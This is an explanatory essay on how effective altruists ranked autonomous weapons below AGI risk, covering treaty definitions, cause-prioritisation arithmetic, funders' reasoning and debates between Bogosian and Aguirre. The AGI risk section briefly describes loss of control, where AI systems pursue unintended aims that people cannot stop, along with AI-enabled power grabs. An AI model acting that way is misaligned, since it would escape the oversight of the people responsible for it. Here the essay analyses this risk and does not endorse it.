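# How effective altruists ranked autonomous weapons against the risk from AGI

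## What is being compared, and who is doing the comparing?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, where a donation or a career does the most good. Many of them have turned to artificial intelligence. Most of those ranked the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, far above the danger from autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with close ties to the movement, campaigned on both. Whether this ranking is right depends on what each term covers, and people on both sides of the argument have used "autonomous weapons" to mean several quite different things.

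### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous weapon*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has nearly the same definition and files the subject under existential risk. Diplomats tend to include identifying targets as well. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a common definition in which such a weapon can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

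States have spent a surprising amount of negotiating time on that extra verb. India, Japan and Singapore want "identify" in the definition because they fear that guided missiles would otherwise count. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate condition would narrow the talks too far. States have also fought over "lethal", a word in the official name of the talks. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Most other states wanted to drop it, since whether a weapon kills depends on how somebody uses it, and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or wreck objects. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to each state's interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave unrestricted. As a compromise, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the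 negotiators' working draft, keeps "lethal" but notes that a weapon can count even when its use kills nobody.

In September 2026 the states agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it for, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He also said that officers may choose a specific group of targets in advance, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and it works out for itself which objects in that category to attack, it still falls within the description.

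Some existing weapons are hard to classify under this definition. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. It narrowly misses the definition above because a person selects the target. Transformer reports that no weapon in use is fully autonomous yet. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a news agency report, says countries already use weapons that can select targets and use force on their own. Much of this disagreement is probably about what "autonomous" means. Ships have long carried defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and those meet the definition. A machine that roams a battlefield for hours, distinguishing many kinds of target and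 ranking them, is much harder to build.

For judging the danger, what the weapon attacks matters more than any of these verbs.

Humanitarian groups worry most about autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrender, and the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It therefore asks for a ban on any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

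**Weapons that target crewed vehicles and military sites** kill people too, but those people are much more likely to be lawful targets. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

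**Weapons that target other machines** include the ships' missile defences, which few people want to ban. The worry is that weapons in this class could undermine strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Very good missile defences could weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent, and autonomous weapons that fight one another could escalate a clash before any officer understands what is happening.

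**Military AI that only advises** falls outside the definition because a person still decides whether to fire. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* nevertheless covers it alongside the weapons, giving early-warning and decision-support systems as examples. One danger it raises is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds provides little safeguard. Bruun and colleagues recount that governments have increasingly discussed this wider field as a separate issue since 2023. A grant for "military AI" may therefore pay for work on nuclear warning systems and do nothing about drones that hunt people.

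### AGI risk

AGI risk is the risk that AGI, or AI with comparable effects on the world, causes a global catastrophe. (Funders often say "transformative AI", which stresses the effects and leaves open how closely the system resembles a human mind.) The catastrophe could come from loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people cannot stop them; from misuse, such as a small group using AI to seize power or create a plague; or from states going to war over the technology or with it. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm that need not end humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who care about future generations treat existential risks as far worse, because after most catastrophes the survivors rebuild.

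A weapon is autonomous if nobody chooses the individual target. That may take only a simple sensor and a trigger, so an autonomous weapon can have very little intelligence. AGI is defined by its ability, and an AGI might never be used with weapons. The two are easy to confuse because both bring to mind machines acting without people.

The two risks partly overlap. Founders Pledge argues that autonomous weapons and other military AI could make great power war and nuclear war more likely, and that military competition over AI could make AGI less safe. If so, some of the harm from autonomous weapons belongs in the estimate of AGI risk, and a comparison that treats the two as separate problems leaves it out.

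### How effective altruists compare causes

Cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, before comparing projects, to decide where the next dollar or working year does most good. The usual method has three tests: scale (how bad the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the funder Open Philanthropy with creating the method, and gives each test a definition precise enough to multiply:

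good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability"), and the third is neglectedness. The middle quantities cancel, so the product is good done per dollar. In practice, people estimate tractability by guessing what share of the problem would be solved if everyone working on it doubled their efforts. To estimate neglectedness, they only need to add up current spending. An extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that has $1 billion.

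The last bracket rests on an assumption of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that if one of two similarly large problems receives ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder. It allows for exceptions, such as fields with fewer than a hundred people, where a newcomer may make everyone else more productive.

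Uncertain outcomes are compared by their expected value, which is the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem is therefore worth the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country faces a flood with a 50% chance of killing 200,000 people, and the world faces a plague with a 1% chance of killing 1 billion. The expected deaths are 100,000 from the flood and 10 million from the plague. Suppose also that charities spend $10 million on preventing each, and that doubling the spending on either would reduce its expected deaths by 1%. Another $10 million would then save 1,000 lives in expectation if spent on the flood and 100,000 if spent on the plague. Spending it on the plague would save a hundred times as many lives in expectation, even though there is a 99% chance that the plague never happens.

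If governments then notice the plague and spend $10 billion on it, doubling that budget still saves 100,000 lives but costs a thousand times as much as before.

| | Expected deaths | Present spending | Lives saved per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 100,000 | $10 million | 100 |
| Plague, neglected | 10 million | $10 million | 10,000 |
| Plague, well funded | 10 million | $10 billion | 10 |

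Money spent on the flood now saves ten times as many lives as money spent on the plague, although the plague is as dangerous as before. Tractability can change the ranking again. If doubling the flood budget prevented only 0.1% of the expected deaths, flood spending would save 10 lives per $1 million, the same as spending on the well-funded plague.

So a person can accept that AGI is the larger danger and still think the next dollar should go to autonomous weapons, if enough other people are already funding work on AGI. A person can also dispute that AGI is the larger danger by disputing the 1%. That number is simply assumed in the invented example, but for AGI it is a judgment about something that has never happened, and most of the ranking depends on it.

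The method's results also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a cause look more or less pressing by redefining it. This would be easy to do with the weapon classes above. For example, someone could combine the scale of "military AI", which includes nuclear war, with the tiny amount spent on campaigns against drones that target people. The resulting score would be high but meaningless, because scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem.

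The money spent on each problem is also hard to count, because people with other aims do some of the safety work. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct" effort, by people who are consciously working on the problem, and corrects for everyone else's contribution under tractability. An army that tests its drones so that they don't hit its own troops is doing some of the safety work on autonomous weapons. Similarly, AI companies that want their products to follow instructions are doing some of the safety work on AGI.

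The comparison also depends on values. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view and judges the size of a problem largely by its effects on future generations. Its scoring table gives a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as saving 1 billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and sensitive to value judgments. A donor who gives less weight to people not yet born would put existential risks less far ahead of other problems.

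### The organisations

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder associated with effective altruism; 80,000 Hours described it as a foundation with billions of dollars of committed funds. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and publishes a ranking of world problems, so its judgments have influenced people's careers more than their donations. Founders Pledge advises donors, many of them entrepreneurs, on where to give.

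The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it shares people and donors with effective altruism but has its own mission of steering powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. It has never needed the movement's ranking to choose its campaigns.

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of organisations that wants a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its central demand is meaningful human control, which means that a person should understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The coalition told governments in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control, and that a key part of this control is users' understanding of how the system functions. Many governments prefer the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the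 circumstances.

The coalition belongs to humanitarian disarmament, the work of banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, covers autonomous weapons in the same survey as cluster munitions, and these campaigners usually group them with such weapons. The campaigners start from a weapon and its victims, whereas effective altruists compare everything a spare dollar might buy. The two groups can therefore agree on every fact about a drone and still disagree about whether to fund a campaign against it.

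The main forum for the coalition's demand is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva. A group of government experts has led the convention's work on autonomous weapons since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. In November 2026 the 128 member states agreed to begin drafting an instrument on these weapons but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

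## Why did most effective altruists put AGI risk first?

Effective altruists have often published their reasons for ranking AGI risk high, but they have rarely published a comparison with autonomous weapons. Readers have to piece together why the weapons ranked so much lower from general arguments about AGI, a few forum posts and the complaints of people who disagreed.

### What the funders and career advisers wrote

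Open Philanthropy first looked into AI in 2015, in a "shallow investigation", the kind of brief study it used to decide where to do more research. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting report, covers two main dangers. Somebody might build a very powerful AI agent whose aims conflict with humanity's, or people might use advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. The report mentions autonomous weapons only in passing. It reproduces some research questions from the Future of Life Institute, including whether to ban some categories of autonomous weapons. It notes that research on long-term risks might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance, unemployment and these weapons. It also says that an AI system able to run a country's entire military strategy would have different strategic implications from autonomous weapons.

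Open Philanthropy's staff worried a good deal about the imagined strategist. The mere expectation that a rival state would get such a system might unsettle nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and a scientific adviser to the organization, suggested that this could be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. The staff thought such risks could be as important as loss of control, and they listed the relative size of the two as a question for later. So in 2015 the movement's largest funder had left open whether military uses of AI ranked below loss of control, and it had not assessed autonomous weapons at all.

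In a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. His case depended on transformative AI, which he defined as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He did not name autonomous weapons. He came closest when he wrote that robotics could change warfare and policing, and that the misuse of surveillance and drones might be a useful starting point for thinking about larger misuse. These developments interested him, but he concluded that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, and he planned to concentrate on the risks with the highest stakes.

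That is about as near as Open Philanthropy came to a written verdict in those years. A reader can infer that autonomous weapons belong with the lesser developments, but Karnofsky gave no estimate of the harm they might do. A year later Daniel Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as the programme officer for this work, mentioned them once, in reply to a question about jobs. He wondered whether autonomous weapons might make governments react dramatically to AI in the short term. In other words, he was thinking of the weapons as something that could disturb AI policy, and he did not discuss the people they might kill. (None of this was official doctrine. In introducing Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the staff insist that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that they often disagree with one another.)

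80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. That year, on its baseline assumptions, it rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than its lowest-rated area, health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Readers could take a quiz to see how other assumptions changed the order.

Forum users noticed that nobody had done the same for the nearer problems. Eevee (January 2020) asked for explicit cause prioritization among them in *What are the most pressing issues in short-term AI policy?* Eevee tentatively suggested that priorities might differ between research, advocacy and implementation, that narrow questions such as fairness in American health care would be easier to evaluate than broad ones, and that AI policy in international development seemed especially neglected. The post doesn't rank the issues or mention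 weapons.

One published ranking does include autonomous weapons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies that transformative AI could enhance, roughly by when they would become dangerous. It lists bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term risks and autonomous drones as an intermediate one, alongside automated strategic command and faster weapons research. A summary, *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, gives hardware as the main constraint on the drones, whereas bioweapons and cyberweapons look feasible sooner. But the analysis covers only misuse, so it doesn't compare drones with loss of control, which would be needed to justify the movement's priorities.

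### Scepticism that few people wrote down

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre (2020), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported a "strong impression" that parts of effective altruism were sceptical of the institute's interest in the subject. He had not seen anyone make the argument in detail or in writing, but he had heard several objections. Some people thought autonomous weapons would do more good than harm. Others thought the weapons were inevitable, or that they were somebody else's problem and working on them was a poor use of effort compared with other causes. In a footnote he added a tactical objection that he considered more pernicious, that campaigning against the weapons would antagonise the US government and reduce the campaigners' influence on other matters.

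A commenter then told Aguirre about two sceptical posts by Kyle Bogosian, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* and *On AI Weapons*, and created the forum's topic page on autonomous weapons so that readers could find them. Aguirre replied that he had seen the posts only after finishing his own piece.

So Aguirre was wrong that nobody had written the scepticism down. Bogosian had argued that the usual fears about autonomous weapons were exaggerated and that banning them might do harm. But that is not a defence of the movement's ranking, because if he is right, effective altruists should stay out of the campaign even if AGI is impossible. Nobody in the discussion could yet point to a written defence of the other view, that these weapons are dangerous but AGI is so much more dangerous that it should come first.

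Effective altruists tested quite hard whether AGI risk deserved attention. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for it and found most of them unconvincing. For the 2016 decision, they requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25. This work did not test whether autonomous weapons deserved less attention, which matters for how much the ranking can be trusted. When a comparison is not written down, nobody can check which weapons the person had in mind, or whether the estimate included wars that the weapons might start. It is also hard to tell when one of the premises has gone out of date.

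Agreement between organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours draws mainly on people who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk. It gives Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as an example. A forum post, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, quotes its policy of regularly surveying experts and advisers "who share our values". Such advisers are well placed to catch a bad argument about AGI, but they probably know less about arms control. Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of his decision.

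Nobody published an estimate of how much more pressing AGI risk is than second-tier causes such as autonomous weapons. The unwritten ranking could still be right, and if AGI risk is a thousand times more pressing, a careful study of those causes would waste time.

### Could AGI do far more harm?

The published case for putting AGI risk first and the objections that Aguirre heard can be combined into one argument. It depends mostly on the claim that AGI could end humanity and autonomous weapons probably could not. The other claims are that fewer people worked on AGI safety, that other groups were already dealing with autonomous weapons, and that a ban on the weapons was unlikely anyway.

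Karnofsky put AI first because he was comparing expected values. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, since people would take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh even a 90% chance that the work would turn out to be irrelevant for the next 20 years. Autonomous weapons have no equally direct route to extinction, because the people who use them generally want to win something and survive.

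The harm from autonomous weapons is more certain than the harm from AGI, but this affects the ranking less than it might seem to. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weapons have received comparatively little attention beside superintelligent AGI, although the risk from them requires fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. But if autonomous weapons were certain to kill 100,000 people, and AGI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion, the expected deaths would be 100,000 from the weapons and 80 million from AGI. Certainty is a reason to put the weapons first only for someone who distrusts small probabilities as a guide to action, or who thinks AGI is too far away to matter. The second position has become harder to hold as AI has improved.

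A stronger objection is that the weapons could cause a much larger war. Aguirre argues that they make conflict between nuclear powers more likely, and estimates that a 10% rise in the probability of nuclear war would cause between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The top of that range is higher than the 80 million in the example above. Anyone who counts only people alive today therefore can't dismiss the weapons just because AGI could cause extinction. They also have to show that the weapons add little to the risk of nuclear war, or that the chance of extinction from AGI is well above 1%.

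Counting future generations strengthens the case for putting AGI risk first, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors. 80,000 Hours says AI would plausibly stay near the top of its general list of problems even without counting future generations, provided AGI is transformative and arrives as soon as 2030. But that list has no entry for autonomous weapons.

### Was AGI safety more neglected?

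AGI risk was neglected in 2015. Open Philanthropy found a few small institutes working on it, two of which (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute) had about $1 million a year each. It also found one large gift, $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. In 2017, Dewey still saw very little money from other funders.

None of them compared these figures with one for autonomous weapons, so the figures don't show that work on AGI risk was more neglected. Aguirre described work on the weapons in much the same terms, with few active organisations and little public awareness.

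The AGI side has also grown. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people now work on AI alignment and control. It puts the total working on all risks from AI below 10,000. That is still few people for a problem of this size. But the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) observes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that a technical safety researcher at some companies can now start on roughly $1 million a year, including shares. Pay that high will attract people out of ordinary ambition.

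How much the growth of AGI safety changes the ranking depends on how much larger AGI risk is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on AGI safety and 100 on autonomous weapons. One more person adds 0.1% to the first group and 1% to the second, so autonomous weapons score ten times higher on neglectedness. If both problems are equally tractable and AGI risk is a thousand times larger, the newcomer still does a hundred times more good working on AGI. If AGI risk is only five times larger, the newcomer should work on autonomous weapons. The growth of AGI safety therefore matters a lot to someone who accepts the argument about nuclear war, and hardly at all to someone who thinks AGI risk is vastly larger.

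Donors face a slightly different choice from workers. Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme struggled from about 2015 to find enough good grants, according to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, largely because few people had the right interests and skills and were also sympathetic to longtermism. When a field lacks people more than money, a donor can believe that AGI is the bigger problem and still find that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

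### Did other groups already have the weapons covered?

Karnofsky expected to give less attention to job losses from automation, partly because they were less neglected, would come gradually and were less likely to be catastrophic. The same reasoning extends easily to autonomous weapons, which an international coalition and the Red Cross were already working on and which were under negotiation at the UN.

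But those groups mostly worked on the laws of war and on weapons that target people. It was much less clear that anyone was addressing the scenario in the argument about nuclear war, where rival forces' machines react to one another faster than officers can follow. Open Philanthropy's staff observed in 2015 that military scenarios had received less analysis than loss of control, even from the institutes that worked on AI risk, and Founders Pledge later called AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded".

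This premise is a reasonable argument against giving more money to the humanitarian campaign. It doesn't justify ignoring military AI altogether, because work done on one set of weapons is not a reason to dismiss the danger from another.

### Was a ban too unlikely?

Several states with large weapons programmes oppose a binding treaty, and they can block one in the Geneva talks, which run by consensus. Some effective altruists also doubted that a law would help even if states agreed to it. One reader of Aguirre's cross-post on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same users, thought it plausible that all legislation in this area was a bad idea. The reader complained that the Future of Life Institute assumed good legislation was obviously available, without showing that any particular law would work and do more good than harm.

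Aguirre thought a ban on some autonomous weapons was achievable. Few companies yet made money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit, and AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them. In an international survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of people opposed the use of such weapons and 22% supported it. Aguirre cited the convention against biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted to start by banning small weapons for killing people, which he thought offered major powers little military advantage.

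Bogosian replied in the comments that it might be relatively easy to reach agreement on autonomous weapons at present, but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". He also expected defence companies to become interested in them. His prediction has held up fairly well. Ukraine now uses drones that need a person only to choose the target, and states still have not agreed to negotiate a binding ban.

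Poor odds of success count against work on AGI as well as against a treaty on autonomous weapons, so an effective altruist who accepts them for AGI can't reject a treaty for that reason alone. Tractability was Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI, and he admitted that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". Dewey conceded that Open Philanthropy was not really sure how to build a field of AI strategy, and that he saw no good ways to slow AI down. They went ahead because the stakes were high and because philanthropists can fund a field for decades.

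A treaty is also only one possible result. Aguirre suggested agreements on proliferation, human control and tracing who launched an attack, as well as more spending on defences against autonomous weapons. A donor might think a ban is hopeless but still believe some of these measures are worth funding.

The argument depends heavily on how much worse AGI would be than autonomous weapons. If it would be a thousand times worse, AGI would probably still come first even if all the other premises were false. If it would be closer to ten times worse, any one of those premises could decide the ranking. Even if AGI ranked far higher, some effective altruists might still be right to work on weapons. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that they could have a hundred times the impact in a job that suits them better, so an experienced arms-control lawyer might do more good by working on weapons.

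### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Effective altruists have recently widened their idea of which AI problems matter, but this has done little to raise the priority of autonomous weapons. In October 2025 MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued that the movement should take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. He thought the neglected parts of that transition were together at least as important as technical alignment and biological risk, and that an additional person would generally do more good working on them than on technical safety. He suggested around 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the movement's classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

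MacAskill's illustrative list of causes includes AI welfare, AI-driven persuasion, AI-assisted coups, and the governance of space, but not autonomous weapons or any other military AI. He did not claim the list was complete, so the omission is not a considered judgment against them. But he was looking specifically for AI problems that the movement had overlooked, and Aguirre had proposed autonomous weapons on the same forum five years earlier.

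80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. By July 2026 the list had seven core problems: losing control of AI, extreme concentration of power, great power conflict, engineered pandemics, climate change, global health and factory farming. It also had six "emerging priorities". Neither group included an entry for autonomous weapons or military AI. The profile with the closest title, *Catastrophic AI misuse*, is about people using AI to develop new weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. 80,000 Hours admits that the list probably has many significant gaps. Its staff may have judged autonomous weapons a low priority, counted them as part of great power conflict, or never considered them separately.

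Founders Pledge investigated military AI before publishing a report on advanced AI in general. In that report, it recommends that donors fund resilience, government capacity, coordination between major global players, and technical safety research. Work on autonomous weapons might qualify under coordination, but it is no longer a separate area.

Some effective altruists now go further and argue that AGI may arrive so soon that work on other problems is close to worthless. They reason that AGI will solve those problems if it goes well, and that nobody will be left to benefit if it goes badly. This is a poor argument against work on autonomous weapons. States compete over weapons because they distrust one another, and having AGI to advise each government would not necessarily change that. The weapons might also do their worst damage before AGI arrives, while governments fear falling behind.

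Short timelines create a practical difficulty because treaties are slow. The expert group in Geneva has already spent nine years on autonomous weapons. If AGI arrives by 2030, a treaty could easily come too late to affect it. MacAskill accepts that most of the causes he recommends would achieve less if AGI were about three years away. But he argues that they would still achieve something, that slower timelines remain possible, and that it is "not at all obvious" that people have the most influence in the scenarios where AGI comes soonest. His argument also supports pursuing a treaty, though it better supports measures that governments could adopt quickly, such as rules for handling an incident between autonomous forces.

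None of this answers the effective altruist who says that work on the weapons keeps all its value but is worth less than work on AGI. That person's case still rests on comparing scale, numbers and odds, and 80,000 Hours, the main career adviser, looks unlikely to make that comparison. It decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI, and it has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to the effects of transformative AI. Autonomous weapons are a borderline case, because they use AI but do not need AGI.

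Autonomous weapons may regain attention as part of the problem of power concentration. 80,000 Hours worries that whoever controls an army's AI systems could use them to seize power. Aguirre similarly warned in 2020 that a weapon unable to disobey its user removes a barrier to atrocities, since human soldiers can refuse an order. Anyone who prioritizes power concentration highly therefore already has a reason to care whether soldiers or machines carry out a government's orders.

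## Would autonomous weapons cost more lives than they save?

Bogosian thought nobody should campaign against autonomous weapons, whereas a donor who ranks AGI risk first might still want somebody to do so. He wrote two sceptical posts, a short one in 2017 and a much longer one in 2019. The second concludes that the weapons are more likely to be good than bad. Bogosian admitted to a lot of uncertainty and thought a reader could justify being neutral, but he argued that even on a neutral view a campaign against the weapons is wasted effort. He also thought the campaign did some harm, because it had most of its influence in Western democracies and so would weaken them against Russia and China.

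Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit and had just begun a research proposal for the Army Research Office when he wrote the first post. He compared autonomous weapons with armies as he knew them. A gun crew fires at coordinates that one person has requested and another has checked, and no one stops to deliberate about whether the killing is moral. He therefore didn't think autonomous weapons would remove much moral judgment from war.

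### How many extra wars would cancel the benefit?

The most obvious benefit of an autonomous weapon is that the soldier it replaces doesn't get killed. Critics usually reply that governments will go to war more readily when they have no soldiers to lose, and that civilians will die in the extra wars. In a 2019 post, Bogosian works out how many extra wars it would take for autonomous weapons to cost more lives than they save.

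Suppose half the people who die in a typical war are civilians. If machines replaced every soldier on both sides, each war would kill half as many people, so wars would have to more than double in frequency before total deaths rose. If 75% of the dead are civilians, each automated war would still kill three quarters as many people, and total deaths would rise if wars became more than a third more frequent. In general, the break-even frequency is the old frequency divided by the civilian share of deaths.

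Bogosian collected figures for recent wars and settled on 50% as a rough expectation for the civilian share of deaths. By his count, civilians made up 0.3% of the dead in the Falklands, 25% in the Donbas, 40% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and at least 73% in Kosovo. These figures mostly cover direct deaths. Including deaths from disease and displacement would raise the civilian share and lower the threshold, though Bogosian pointed out that alternatives to war, such as economic sanctions, also kill people indirectly. He thought the number of wars was highly unlikely to double, because even a government with a fully automated army would expect to lose many civilians.

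The calculation assumes that both sides automate, and the benefit shrinks if only one does. Bogosian's figures for deaths in the whole Iraq War are 4,800 for the coalition, 35,000 for Iraqi combatants and 100,000 for Iraqi civilians. If only the coalition had replaced its soldiers, it would have prevented 4,800 of these 139,800 deaths, or 3.4%. A 3.6% rise in the frequency of such wars would then cancel the benefit.

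The worry that autonomous weapons would make war more frequent is also most plausible for wars like this, since Western voters dislike losing soldiers in distant countries. Bogosian accepted that the argument made more sense here, but replied that operations to stabilise a country are good at least half the time, so having more of them might not be bad. A reader objected that the Islamic State might never have found room to expand if nobody had destabilised Iraq. Casualty figures can't show whether Bogosian is right about these wars, because his conclusion depends on a favourable view of Western intervention.

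In his 2017 post, Bogosian argued that automation gives a government no new reason to fight if it minds losing machines as much as losing equally capable soldiers. He calculated that, if half of deaths were civilian, automation would increase total deaths only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought automation could either increase or reduce deaths, with better results in wars of national security than in foreign interventions.

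Governments consider more than soldiers' lives when deciding whether to fight. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a study by the American research institute RAND, uses game theory to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success and making war cheaper. This shows that a government might fight more even if it cared nothing for its soldiers, though the model can't show how often that would happen.

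Bogosian noticed that remote control would have the same effect on governments as autonomy, because either way no soldier is at risk. He used this to argue against a ban, since armies would switch to remote-controlled vehicles and the temptation to fight would remain. It also weakens his own case. If armies can keep their soldiers out of danger by remote control, a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to few of the deaths he hoped to prevent. The exception is a battlefield where the enemy jams the radio link that remote control needs. That exception could be large, but it is much narrower than the replacement of every soldier in every war.

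### Accountability and accidents

Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Bogosian replied that armies already punish people who did not pull the trigger, and that those held responsible could range from the commander who sent the weapon somewhere unsuitable to the manufacturer that failed to meet its specification. When a reader pointed out how rarely anyone has stood trial for war crimes, he answered that this suggested there was little accountability to lose. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that autonomous weapons would reduce accountability, but it does not address the concerns of people who want accountability to improve.

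On accidents, he argued that no army will adopt a machine that cannot tell its own troops from the enemy, and that a machine able to do this could also tell the enemy from civilians. The second claim is doubtful. An army can put beacons on its own troops but not on a farmer with a rifle or an enemy soldier trying to surrender, and it can win battles with a machine that recognises neither.

His best example was the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, which he found had killed two people in accidents. He then looked at four American ships that had suffered fatal attacks or collisions, and estimated that manual guns would have put 36 more sailors aboard, two or three of whom would have died. These numbers are small, and there are few civilians at sea, so the example supports automatic defences on ships better than machines that target people in towns.

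### The risk of a nuclear war

In a 2020 post, Aguirre grants that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives, but argues that this hardly matters if the weapons make nuclear war even slightly more likely.

Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to fight each other in clashes that nobody can foresee and that move too quickly for officers to stop. Officers need to know what their own weapons will do, but in a fight between autonomous weapons the enemy can exploit anything predictable, so each side has a reason to make its machines harder to predict. Each side also has a reason to make them react faster, because a weapon that paused to let somebody check for a mistake would be at a disadvantage.

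A clash like this would begin with conventional weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), describe several ways it could escalate. For instance, autonomous cyber tools might accidentally enter a rival's sensitive military networks during a crisis, or a third party might use autonomous systems to provoke a fight between two others. Horowitz and his colleagues also allow that autonomous systems could instead narrow the gap between nuclear powers and make them rely less on nuclear weapons.

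Aguirre put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers, and that it has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Autonomous forces would spare the N soldiers but change the probability to Py. Expected deaths are then:

- with human forces, N + PnM
- with autonomous forces, PyM

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra deaths that automation causes:

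(Py − Pn)M − N

The post mistakenly gives the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N). This multiplies the soldiers' lives by the change in probability, although automation spares those soldiers whether or not a nuclear war follows. Under this formula, any increase in nuclear risk would mean that automation loses more lives than it saves. With the correct formula, automation breaks even when the increase in probability equals N/M.

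For N = 50,000 and M = 4 billion, the break-even increase is 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000. If automation raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.001 percentage points, the printed formula would give about 40,000 extra deaths, while the correct one would give 10,000 lives saved.

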